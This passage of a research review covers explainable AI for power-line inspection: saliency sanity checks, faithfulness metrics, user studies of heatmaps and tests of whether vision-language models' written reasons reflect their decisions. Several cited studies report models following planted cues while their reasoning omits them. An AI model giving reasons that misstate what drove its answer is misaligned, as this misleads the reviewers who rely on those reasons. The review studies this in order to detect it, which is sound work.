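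### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility measures compare the heatmap with an outline a person drew around the object. The energy-based pointing game calculates what share of the heatmap's total value lies inside the outline. If the values add up to 200 and 120 is on the broken shell, the score is 60%. The plain pointing game only checks whether the hottest pixel is inside. A third measure keeps the hottest part of the heatmap and calculates its overlap with the outlined object, in the same way as for boxes. A variant called Bbox adjusts for the object's size.

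None of these measures involves running the model again, so a program that painted a red patch on every broken shell would score perfectly, even if the detector's output did not depend on the shells.

To measure faithfulness, the software changes the picture and runs the model again. One measure, the drop, is the percentage by which the score falls when everything outside the highlighted area is hidden. If the score for "broken" goes from 0.80 to 0.76, the drop is 5%. A small drop suggests that the highlighted area contains most of what the score depends on. Another measure, the increase, is the share of images whose score rises when the rest is hidden, which can happen if something in the background was lowering the score.

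Neither measure penalises a highlight for being too big, so a heatmap that marked the whole photograph would have a drop of zero. The deletion and insertion tests that Ben Hassine used on vehicle images partly avoid this problem because they change the picture gradually.

### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check. The tester makes a heatmap with the trained model, then randomizes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) one layer at a time, from last to first, making a new heatmap after each layer. By the end, the model has lost everything it learned about insulators. If the final heatmap still marks the broken rim, it wasn't showing what the model had learned.

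Grad-CAM passed this check. Guided backpropagation, which traces influence back to the pixels but discards negative values on the way, produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how much of the model was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' heatmaps to get finer detail, did the same. The names are easy to confuse, so a utility should ask which method a vendor means by "Grad-CAM".

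Looking at the heatmaps isn't always enough to judge the result. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although many of the values had switched between positive and negative. The tester should therefore compare the values as well.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied the check to three detectors, each with four heatmap methods. They used 15 detections to score how sensitive the heatmaps were to randomisation. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the other two methods scored 5. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network lacks the units at which the method discards negative values. A utility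 should therefore check the combination of detector and heatmap method it plans to use.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the check's result depends on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate the method further. Even a method that drew random specks would pass, because its heatmap would differ each time, so passing doesn't establish much. The check also requires access to the model's weights, so a utility that buys its detector will usually have to ask the vendor to run it.

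### Five heatmap methods on towers and lines

In *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection*, Clement, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured both the faithfulness and the plausibility of explanations on photographs of power lines. They designed their system for field engineers who photograph equipment with a phone. Cloud software would identify the equipment, assess its condition and update the maintenance records. Users could also upload a photograph to a web application and see its heatmap.

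The experiment tested only the identification. It used TTPLA, a public set of 1,242 aerial photographs with 8,987 labelled cables and towers. The labels distinguish three types of tower but don't cover defects. Clement and colleagues used DeepLabv3-ResNet101, a model that assigns each pixel to a category. They trained it on 80% of the photographs, shrunk to 500 by 500 pixels, and kept the rest for testing. They then compared five methods related to Grad-CAM. All the figures except the times are percentages, and lower is better for the drop and the time.

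| Measure | GradCAM | GradCAM++ | HiResCAM | XGradCAM | ScoreCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based pointing game | 50.49 | 58.13 | 60.81 | 57.94 | 54.01 |
| Overlap | 47.94 | 53.22 | 52.19 | 53.09 | 51.94 |
| Bbox | 48.39 | 52.24 | 41.69 | 47.81 | 43.95 |
| Drop | 5.21 | 5.17 | 5.01 | 5.94 | 7.34 |
| Increase | 52.57 | 54.66 | 55.93 | 55.01 | 47.19 |
| Time (seconds) | 3.21 | 4.20 | 3.13 | 4.43 | 52.50 |

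HiResCAM was the fastest method and the best on both faithfulness measures. On plausibility, it had the largest share of its energy on the object, while GradCAM++ led on the other two measures. Clement and colleagues chose HiResCAM for the rest of their work.

That was a reasonable choice, but the differences in faithfulness are small. HiResCAM led GradCAM++ by 1.3 points on the increase, which is about three photographs if the researchers scored one heatmap for each of the roughly 250 test photographs. HiResCAM also came last on Bbox, which could matter if the heatmap is meant to show an engineer where to look. The evidence in the table is stronger against ScoreCAM, which was the least faithful on both measures and about 17 times slower than HiResCAM.

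The ranking may also differ for another model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested explanations on breast MRI scans by deleting the most highlighted patches first and averaging the model's confidence as it fell, so a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417, and deletion in random order 0.512. The model was a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one used on the towers, and it classified only 57% of the test cases correctly.

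The scores also depended on how Poolpol and colleagues deleted the patches. For the figures above, they blocked the patches inside the network, which they consider the soundest method for a transformer. When they painted the patches black instead, HiResCAM scored 0.358 and random order 0.355, so HiResCAM appeared no better than chance. This is probably because the model had never been trained on scans with black squares and reacted to the squares themselves. On an insulator, a black square at the rim might look like a missing piece.

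*Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise reports that rankings change depending on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several faithfulness measures and reporting where they disagree, because the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. A utility could therefore repeat the test with blurred and with grey patches, and include a random heatmap for comparison. The table for towers and lines does not include one.

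### Using heatmaps to correct the labels

In the second part of their study, Clement and colleagues used HiResCAM to find out why the model made errors. An expert in segmentation models and explanation methods examined heatmaps for training photographs of increasing difficulty. The model traced cables well against a plain background but did worse when the background contained objects similar to cables. According to the heatmaps, the model relied on the cable and the area right next to it, and made too little use of the wider scene.

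The expert recommended enlarging the training labels on thin objects such as cables. The expert also recommended labeling objects that the model confused with cables, such as white road markings, so that it could learn the difference. The researchers then retrained the model and tested it on the original test set.

The overlap between the predicted and labelled cables rose from 55.06% to 58.11%. The overlap for towers barely changed, rising from 94.75% to 94.78% for wooden towers, for example. The average over the four categories rose from 83.94% to 84.72%, almost entirely because of the cables.

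This is a good example of how explanations might help a developer repair a model. The test set stayed the same, so more generous test labels can't explain the gain. But the study had no control to separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the better labels. Someone who looked only at the model's output might also have noticed that it confused road markings with cables, and might have suggested the same changes. A fairer test would give a second expert the same photographs and time but no heatmaps, then compare the two retrained models.

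Clement and colleagues also report only one result for each version of the model. Some of the three-point gain could be due to random choices in training, which changed one model's average by several points in the State Grid test. No inspectors or field engineers took part in their study, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps would help anyone judge a piece of equipment.

A utility could still copy the procedure, because the heatmap only has to point to a possible fix, and retesting the model shows whether the fix works. Even an unfaithful heatmap might occasionally lead to a useful change. If a change doesn't help, the utility loses the time spent relabeling and retraining.

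### An engineer's ratings of crack heatmaps

Samsami and Nassar (2026), in *Faithful but Not Plausible?*, asked an engineer to judge heatmaps, though of cracks in bridge decks rather than power lines. They trained two small convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small, and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, to recognise cracked concrete. All three were more than 90% accurate, yet they missed between 35% and 44% of the cracked patches. The researchers made heatmaps only for cracks the models found, so their results don't apply to missed cracks.

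Like Ben Hassine, they measured faithfulness by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. A higher result is better, and a negative one suggests the heatmap isn't faithful. A civil engineer then rated 71 heatmaps from 1 (does not capture the crack) to 3 (fully captures it), without knowing which model or method had produced them.

| Method | ResNet-18: gap | Rating | MobileNetV3: gap | Rating | ViT-Tiny: gap | Rating |
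|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.580 | 2.71 | 0.417 | 2.78 | −0.040 | 1.17 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.359 | 2.60 | 0.206 | 2.43 | −0.439 | 1.00 |
| Score-CAM | 0.597 | 2.80 | 0.480 | 2.50 | −0.101 | 1.40 |
| SHAP | 0.490 | 1.25 | 0.526 | 1.00 | – | – |

SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the score among the pixels. It had the best gap on MobileNetV3 but by far the lowest ratings on both convolutional networks. Its highlights were scattered specks that didn't follow the crack, so the engineer couldn't use them, however well they reflected the model. Samsami and Nassar conclude that agencies should not choose a method by its faithfulness score alone.

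They also write that SHAP would be the recommended method if only faithfulness mattered. Their figures don't quite support this, because Score-CAM has a slightly higher average gap on the two convolutional networks (0.54 against 0.51). The engineer also rated Score-CAM highly, so an agency using these networks could have had a method that did well on both faithfulness and the engineer's rating.

Samsami and Nassar describe the overall correlation between faithfulness and plausibility as positive but moderate. Calculated from the table, it is about 0.57 across all 11 combinations but about −0.1 across the eight that use convolutional networks, mostly because of SHAP. The positive correlation therefore depends on the transformer, for which every method did badly on both measures. Eleven data points are very few, and each rating is the average of one engineer's scores for only four to nine heatmaps.

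The automated plausibility measures didn't always match the engineer's opinion either. On the transformer, Score-CAM's hottest pixel fell on the crack in 62% of patches from a second dataset, compared with 50% on ResNet-18. But the engineer rated Score-CAM lower on the transformer (1.40) than on ResNet-18 (2.80). The images were different, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, having a few experienced reviewers rate a sample of heatmaps takes little effort and can expose problems that the automated measures miss.

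### Testing written reasons

When a vision-language model writes that a shell is broken because a piece is missing, a reviewer can check whether the piece is missing, but not whether the model used that evidence to reach its answer. Testing that requires changing the picture or the question and seeing how this affects the answer and the reason.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) edits the evidence that the model cites. Its software picks out a feature mentioned in the model's reason, changes it with an image editor, and checks that the rest of the picture is largely unchanged. It then gives the model the edited picture with the same question. For the shell, the editor would restore the missing piece. If the model still answers that the shell is broken because a piece is missing, its reason doesn't depend on the picture in the way it implies. The model can still be right to call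 the shell broken if it now cites a real crack elsewhere.

The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and the position of objects in space. A model passes an item only if both its answer and its reason fit the edited picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 0.60, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The models generally corrected their answers more often than their reasons, so a reason might still cite a feature that was no longer there. A language model graded the responses and agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence against the explanation, but a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency.

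*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test with eight models and about 5,300 pairs of images. The researchers removed one object from each picture and measured how much the model's answer probabilities shifted. Faithful reasons would tend to mention the objects whose removal shifted the probabilities most.

The correlation was weak, averaging 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models answered first and explained afterwards. When they wrote out their reasoning before answering, it fell to 0.20 and 0.13. This is surprising, because reasoning that comes before the answer looks more like a record of how the model reached it. The result held for all eight models on both datasets, so utilities may want to ask an inspection model for its verdict first. But they would also need to check which order gives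 more accurate verdicts.

Other tests add a misleading cue. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera, and thickened the outline of one box in some pictures. When this changed a model's answer, its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the outline. Models were more likely to mention a written hint, especially if they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Inspection photographs often contain boxes and arrows, and a box drawn by a detector could influence a second model meant to check the finding.

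A model can mention a misleading cue and still follow it, as Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What They Say*, using 50 pictures of coloured polygons. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B named every colour correctly without cues. When marks on the picture indicated a wrong colour, it chose that colour in 44 of the 50 cases, and in 40 of those its reason didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong colour, the errors rose to 49, but only six of the reasons mentioned neither cue. Someone who judged the model by how often its reasons mentioned the cues would have thought it was improving.

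In 35 of those 49 errors, the reason mentioned the hint but not the marks. When told to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, the model still made 39 errors on 40 of the pictures, though it now mentioned a cue with every error.

Testers can also edit the reasoning itself and check whether the answer changes to match. Basu (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, does this with medical models, for example by changing the side of the body or the severity of a finding. If someone changes "a piece is missing" to "the rim is intact" and the model still concludes that the shell is broken, the written reasoning probably didn't determine the verdict. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that edited reasoning is unlike the text a model normally produces, and that some hidden factor may influence both the reasoning and the answer.

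*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on power lines, but it doesn't test whether a model's written reasons are faithful. In the study, a language model graded how well another model had traced the lines in drone images, giving a score, a confidence value and a written reason. The scores were highly consistent when the researchers repeated the same image, and confidence fell appropriately as they added fog, rain or glare. For the written reasons, they measured only how much the wording overlapped between runs. Their design sensibly uses only the score and the confidence for safety decisions.

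None of the faithfulness tests of written reasons described here used inspection photographs, and most of the models were small open ones, so a utility would have to test its own system. The planted-cue test is probably the easiest to copy. The utility could take 50 photographs of shells it knows are broken and that the model classifies correctly, add the note "last inspection: sound" to the question, and run the model again. It would then count how many verdicts change and how many of the reasons given for the changed verdicts mention the note.

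## What explanations do to inspectors' accuracy and trust

An explanation can be faithful to the detector without helping the reviewer. Testing whether it helps requires showing the same photographs to one group of reviewers with explanations and to another without, then counting the defects each group misses. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with power-line inspectors.

The nearest power-line work does not test how explanations affect inspectors' accuracy or trust. *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* (2026) describes a pilot on five feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation towards customers. Field staff photographed the equipment with smartphones, and the software identified 1,222 defects. The utility recorded 84 of these as repaired during the study. The pilot shows that staff can use such a system.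 *Exploiting Explanations to Detect Misclassifications of Deep Learning Models* proposes software that checks the explanations for drone images automatically, because experts would find it tedious to examine them all.

The best evidence on how explanations affect people therefore comes from experiments with circuit boards, chest X-rays and pictures of chocolate. How far the results apply to inspecting towers depends on the details of the experiments.

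### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps on 48 employees of a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland, with an average of 13.8 years of work experience. Each judged photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which were defective, for example because a component was missing or faced the wrong way. The workers had 35 minutes in total and could always compare the board with a picture of a sound one.

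The AI gave each board a score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. They randomly chose 22 workers to receive only the score, and the other 26 also received a heatmap showing where a defect might be. Together, the workers made 9,600 judgements.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
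|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Seconds per board | 5.0 | 4.9 | – |

Workers who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who saw only scores, and no slower. The journal version of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points for the gain in balanced accuracy, so the benefit could be modest or very large. Six of the original 56 workers ran out of time, five of them in the score-only group, but including all 56 barely changes the estimate.

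The workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. Most of their errors came from overruling it when it was right. The AI judged 195 of the 200 boards correctly, and each of these workers overruled about 13 of those correct judgments, compared with about three for each worker with heatmaps. That gap accounts for roughly 95% of the difference in errors between the groups. The workers might also have overruled the AI less if the researchers had told them it was right 97.5% of the time. This would have been much simpler than adding heatmaps, but the experiment didn't test it.

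The AI was wrong about only five boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The score-only group accepted a wrong output 15 times out of 110, and the heatmap group four times out of 130. The difference is statistically significant, but it's hard to generalise from five boards to the errors an AI might make on other equipment.

Workers with heatmaps also found almost exactly the same share of defects as the AI alone. They caught nearly all the defects it had missed, so they must have dismissed about 7% of those it had correctly flagged. The same calculation gives 17% to 19% for the score-only group. A utility that relies on reviewers to confirm flags should therefore measure how many real defects they dismiss, because a better detector won't help if reviewers reject what it finds.

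Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people who had no particular experience of the work, and added a group that worked without AI.

| | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects found | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | – | 65.8% | 79.1% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points in this group, nearly as much as the 7.7 points in the factory. So people don't seem to need years of experience to benefit from a heatmap on this task. Even with heatmaps, though, the group did much worse than the AI alone. The factory experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether or how much the AI's score helped the experienced workers.

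### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues also asked 113 radiologists in the United States to decide whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion (an abnormal spot or mass). Seven of the X-rays did. The AI was a neural network trained on more than 200,000 X-rays. Again, everyone received a score, and 52 of the radiologists also received heatmaps, which were made with Grad-CAM.

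| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions recognised | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI outputs accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Radiologists with heatmaps didn't find any more lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. They reported a lesion on about 23% of the clear X-rays, compared with about 32% for radiologists who had only the score. Senoner and colleagues suggest that both groups were cautious because missing a lesion is worse than reporting one that isn't there.

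The heatmaps also made the radiologists less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This evidence is limited, because it again depends on only five images and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Still, the radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more whether it was right or wrong, whereas the heatmaps at Siemens helped workers tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones.

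Agreeing more often with an AI that is right 90% of the time will usually improve a person's results. On average, each radiologist with heatmaps made about four fewer errors on the 45 X-rays the AI judged correctly, and about 0.3 more on the five it got wrong. A utility that looked only at overall accuracy would see a clear improvement but wouldn't notice that its reviewers had become slightly worse at catching the detector's mistakes, which is a large part of why they are there.

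### Misplaced highlights on chocolate

Neither experiment separated heatmaps that marked the right place from those that didn't. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) did so in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. They wrote the AI's verdicts themselves and placed each highlight by hand instead of using a real model.

In each of two experiments, 30 students looked at pictures of a mould with 81 chocolate bars in three rows and had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars had a small fault. Before each picture, a message showed whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. For half of the pictures with AI support, a red box also marked any fault the AI reported. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

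The second experiment was harder because Müller and colleagues used only fractures, which people had missed most often in the first, and no longer let participants look at a picture of an intact mould for comparison. The table gives the share of wrong answers in each situation.

| What the AI did | Share of pictures | Experiment 1: no box | With box | Experiment 2: no box | With box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
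| Flagged a faulty mould, box on the fault | 47% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Flagged a faulty mould, box on a sound bar | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Cleared a sound mould | 23% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Flagged a sound mould | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. In the harder experiment, correctly placed boxes nearly eliminated errors, while misplaced ones almost doubled them. Across all pictures, the boxes still cut errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second, and answers came an average of 0.3 and 1.2 seconds sooner, respectively.

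The eye tracking helps explain the errors with misplaced boxes. In the harder experiment, participants looked at the rest of the mould for 2.6 seconds when there was no box and 1.6 seconds when there was a misplaced one. The share of cases in which their eyes landed on the real fault fell from 75% to 54%. In the first experiment, the time fell from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds and the share from 86% to 76%. Participants didn't answer any faster overall, because they spent the time they saved looking at the fault-free bar in the box.

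The AI correctly judged the mould faulty, but the bar marked in its explanation was sound. Participants checked that bar, found nothing wrong with it and seem to have concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. They trusted the explanation enough to stop searching, and therefore rejected a correct verdict. Too much trust in the verdict itself does not explain the error, because anyone who had accepted it without looking would have been right.

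Something similar could easily happen in a tower inspection. Suppose a classifier correctly flags a photograph of a worn hook, but the heatmap marks a sound hanger plate instead. The reviewer checks the plate and dismisses the flag. The utility's records will then show a false alarm, and a model retrained on those records will learn the reviewer's mistake.

Müller and colleagues point out that misplaced boxes were no worse than having the AI miss the fault altogether. People with boxes made errors about half the time in both cases, so a correct verdict gave no benefit when the box was misplaced.

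A good average can also hide a concentrated problem. In the harder experiment, participants with boxes each missed about nine of the 85 faulty moulds that the AI had correctly flagged, compared with about 27 for those without boxes. But about eight of the nine had a misplaced box. This may be an acceptable trade-off if a real model misplaces its highlights at random, but much less so if it always misplaces them on the same kind of defect, such as worn hooks on freshly painted steel.

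A follow-up experiment used moulds with several faults, only some of which the boxes marked. The project behind these studies, listed by the German research funding body DFG, had predicted that people would rely too heavily on highlights in such cases. Müller and colleagues report that a small group of participants did stop looking for more faults once they saw one marked, though most evidently kept searching. A tower photograph can easily show both a bird's nest and a damaged insulator, so even a few reviewers who stop at the nest could miss many damaged insulators over a season.

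Highlights may also change how serious a defect looks. In a later experiment (Müller, *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*), people looked at pictures of faulty chocolate bars and decided whether to keep or discard them. Heatmaps had no effect on average, but they led people to discard more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. This happened only when people relied on the heatmap without looking at the original picture. A utility makes a similar judgment when it decides whether a worn hook needs replacing today or within a year, so reviewers should grade the damage on the plain photograph.

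### Earlier research on visual cues

Researchers have studied similar effects since at least the early 1990s, under the name visual cueing. In these experiments, a cue such as an arrow or a circle marks a possible target, and people decide whether it is one. Müller and colleagues review this work and report that cues consistently help a great deal when they are right and do a great deal of harm when they are wrong.

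In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient had no cancer when there was a tumour elsewhere in the image. Other researchers found the same effect, known as attentional tunnelling, in luggage screening, keyhole surgery and searches for military targets in terrain photographs.

Several features that make cues more useful also make them riskier. People benefit more from cues that are usually right, but they also come to depend on them, so an occasional wrong cue does more damage. Cues also help more on difficult tasks, and wrong ones do more damage there. When researchers drew complete circles around suspected tumours, instead of dashed circles or a pair of bars, people found more of the tumours inside the marked area and fewer of those outside it. A solid red box around a hook may therefore be the most effective way to draw attention to it and also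 the most likely to distract from a cracked insulator nearby.

The effect also depends on the person. In luggage screening, cues helped most when screeners had little experience or the target was hard to recognise. In mammography, cues improved the results of weaker readers but made the best readers worse. If the same is true of line inspection, a utility that looks only at its reviewers' average results could miss a decline among the best ones. To detect it, the utility would need to compare each reviewer's results with and without explanations, which takes many more images than comparing group averages.

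### How much of this applies to photographs of towers

Heatmaps helped Siemens workers catch the AI's errors, made radiologists slightly worse at catching them, and led students to miss faults when the highlight was in the wrong place. Differences between the experiments explain much of the apparent conflict between these results.

| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays | Chocolate | Towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
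| Participants | Experienced workers | Radiologists | Students | Usually experienced reviewers |
| Source of highlights | Comparison with sound boards | Grad-CAM | Placed by hand | Detector's boxes, sometimes heatmaps |
| Images with a defect | 14% | 14% | 67% | Probably far fewer |
| AI verdicts that were wrong | 2.5% | 10% | 20% | Depends on the detector |
| Correct flags with a misplaced highlight | Not reported | Not reported | 18% | Depends on the method |
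| Is the defect obvious once marked? | Usually | Often not | Yes | Depends on the defect |

Expertise is probably not the main reason for the differences, because people without experience benefited almost as much from the circuit-board heatmaps as the factory workers did. The students also benefited overall. Misplaced highlights caused the harm in the chocolate experiments. If only a few heatmaps at Siemens were misplaced, they could have caused the same harm there without anyone noticing.

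The Siemens heatmaps may also have been unusually reliable. The AI compared each photograph with pictures of defect-free boards of the same type, and the heatmap showed where they differed. The heatmap was therefore close to the calculation that produced the score, whereas Grad-CAM has to reconstruct what influenced a neural network. The method works because defect-free boards of one type look nearly identical. Photographs of undamaged towers taken from different angles vary much more, so a utility can't expect heatmaps of the same quality from it.

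The workers also received a heatmap for every board, including those the AI had scored as sound. If the AI detected signs of a defect but still scored the board 90 or above, the heatmap could still have drawn attention to the defect. In the chocolate experiments, no box appeared when the AI missed a fault, and access to boxes made no significant difference to how many of these faults people found. Most power-line detectors also show no box for defects they miss, so their explanations are unlikely to help reviewers find those defects.

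The difficulty of judging the marked spot seems to matter most for false alarms. A worker comparing a highlighted component with the reference picture can quickly see whether anything is wrong, and the students easily rejected boxes on sound chocolate. But a faint shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous even when a radiologist looks directly at it, and a red patch might make it seem more suspicious. This could explain why the radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's errors, although the experiment didn't test the reason.

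Tower photographs include both kinds of defect. A missing cap or a broken insulator shell is usually obvious once someone points to it, so the Siemens results are a reasonable guide for these. Light rust or a shallow groove in a hook may still be hard to judge, more like a shadow on an X-ray. A photograph of a whole tower also resembles the chocolate mould, since it contains dozens of similar fittings and searching the rest after checking the marked one takes effort. A misplaced highlight is probably most risky in these whole-tower photographs.

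A utility will probably gain less from heatmaps than these experiments imply. In all of them, the comparison group received a score or verdict that did not show where the defect was. Power-line detectors normally draw a box around the defect already, and the chocolate experiments used a box as the explanation. Much of the benefit may have come from showing people where to look, in which case adding a heatmap to a box would achieve little. Heatmaps are more useful when the model only classifies the whole image.

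The other difference is the share of flags that are correct. At Siemens, 26 of the AI's 29 flags were correct, compared with only 15% in the earlier example of a utility with a 1% defect rate. A reviewer who finds that most highlighted parts are sound might start to ignore the highlights, or might habitually glance at the box, dismiss it and move on. The experiments here can't show which is more likely, but habitually dismissing flags would make the problem with misplaced highlights worse.

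### User studies of bridges, a canal and a nuclear site

Several studies involve infrastructure, but they mostly compare people using AI with people working without it. Those comparisons can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer.

*An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system intended for nuclear facilities. Six participants each drove a small wheeled robot around an enclosure twice, for three minutes each time, and counted the cracks in printed pictures of concrete. In one run they had a plain video feed, and in the other they also saw boxes and confidence scores from an AI detector. Half of them started with the AI, and the researchers rearranged the pictures between runs.

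Average accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, and all six participants did better with the AI. They rated the mental demand of the work at 3.2 out of 10 with the AI, compared with 7.8 without it. Their frustration hardly changed (4.8 with the AI and 5.0 without it), partly because false alarms and a slight delay in the display distracted them from driving.

A gain of 30 points is large, but the study tested only six people, with one short trial for each condition. The researchers also recorded the total number of cracks each person reported, so a missed crack and a false alarm could cancel out. Because the robot's driver had to steer and inspect at the same time, the AI may have helped more than it would help a reviewer at a desk.

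Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, simulated a drone inspection of a bridge with either no AI or an assistant that was 80% accurate. They recorded biometric data and eye movements to identify what accompanies human errors. Alertness, mental effort and how people scanned the picture could all affect performance, and the patterns associated with missing something depended on whether people had the AI. This fits the chocolate results, in which highlights changed where people looked. It also suggests that inspectors' habits from unaided work may not serve them as well when they use a detector.

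*Evaluating Trust in AI-Assisted Bridge Inspection through VR* (2024), from Virginia Tech, studied how people interact with AI tools during bridge maintenance simulated in virtual reality, with each participant working under more than one condition. It emphasises that security and trust are important for getting inspectors to adopt these tools. This is useful for designing such tools, but it isn't evidence that explanations help inspectors find more defects.

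*Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (2025), a study of culverts under the canal in New York state, comes closer to showing how experts and others treat an AI's reasons. A vision-language model marked possible defects and gave its reasoning, then took closer pictures and described what they showed. Overall, experts from the New York Canal Corporation and non-experts agreed with 68% of the areas it first proposed and rated its final descriptions 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 3.

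Non-experts readily accepted the model's reasons for the boxes it drew on culvert images because the reasons sounded sensible, but they doubted that it had found every defect. Experts were better at rejecting boxes that marked nothing important, and more confident that the model had already found the few critical defects. The researchers suggest having non-experts review the images first to save the experts time. This seems risky if non-experts can also remove images from the queue, since they were more easily persuaded by a plausible reason. The experts' confidence may have been justified, but only an independent inspection of the culverts could establish that.

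### When people trust the AI more but catch fewer of its errors

Trust came up repeatedly on a panel of utility managers covered by T&D World. Many studies measure trust by asking people how far they trust the system, but this is a poor way to tell whether they rely on it in the right cases.

At Siemens, heatmaps greatly improved the workers' decisions but hardly changed their stated trust. Asked whether they could trust the AI, workers with heatmaps gave an average rating of 5.04 out of 7, compared with 4.86 for those without. The radiologists' averages were 4.07 with heatmaps and 3.87 without. These ratings alone don't reveal that heatmaps helped the workers overrule wrong outputs and had the opposite effect on the radiologists.

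Senoner and colleagues also measured trust by behaviour, as the share of the AI's correct outputs that people accepted. This is better than a questionnaire because it records what people did. But a reviewer who accepted every output without looking would score 100%, so the measure must be read alongside the share of wrong outputs that people overruled.

Written explanations seem especially good at increasing trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people heatmaps and other graphics that explained an AI's decisions, with and without a description written by a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised their stated trust by 0.26 points and their sense of understanding by 0.35. Both rose most among people with the least experience of such graphics. The researchers measured how people felt about the AI, not whether they made better decisions,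 so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much, and showing a heatmap with the text reduced the problem. Perhaps the heatmap gave them something to check against the image, whereas fluent text is convincing by itself. The quality of the explanations also mattered, including whether they were factually correct when the advice was correct. For utilities considering vision-language models, the heatmap result is an argument for always showing where in the photograph the supposed defect is.

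*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and argues that it's a mistake to expect explanations to align people's trust with the AI's abilities. In an experiment it cites, people took the presence of explanations as a sign that the AI was competent, instead of judging what each one said. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This doesn't always happen, since the heatmaps in the Siemens study helped people overrule wrong outputs. But the experiment still means that reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing an explanation.

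To measure justified reliance, a utility needs to know what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, does this by recording each person's decision before and after they see the AI's output. It then uses two measures, which apply when the person and the AI disagree at first:

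Justified switching = cases where the person switches to the AI's correct answer / cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong

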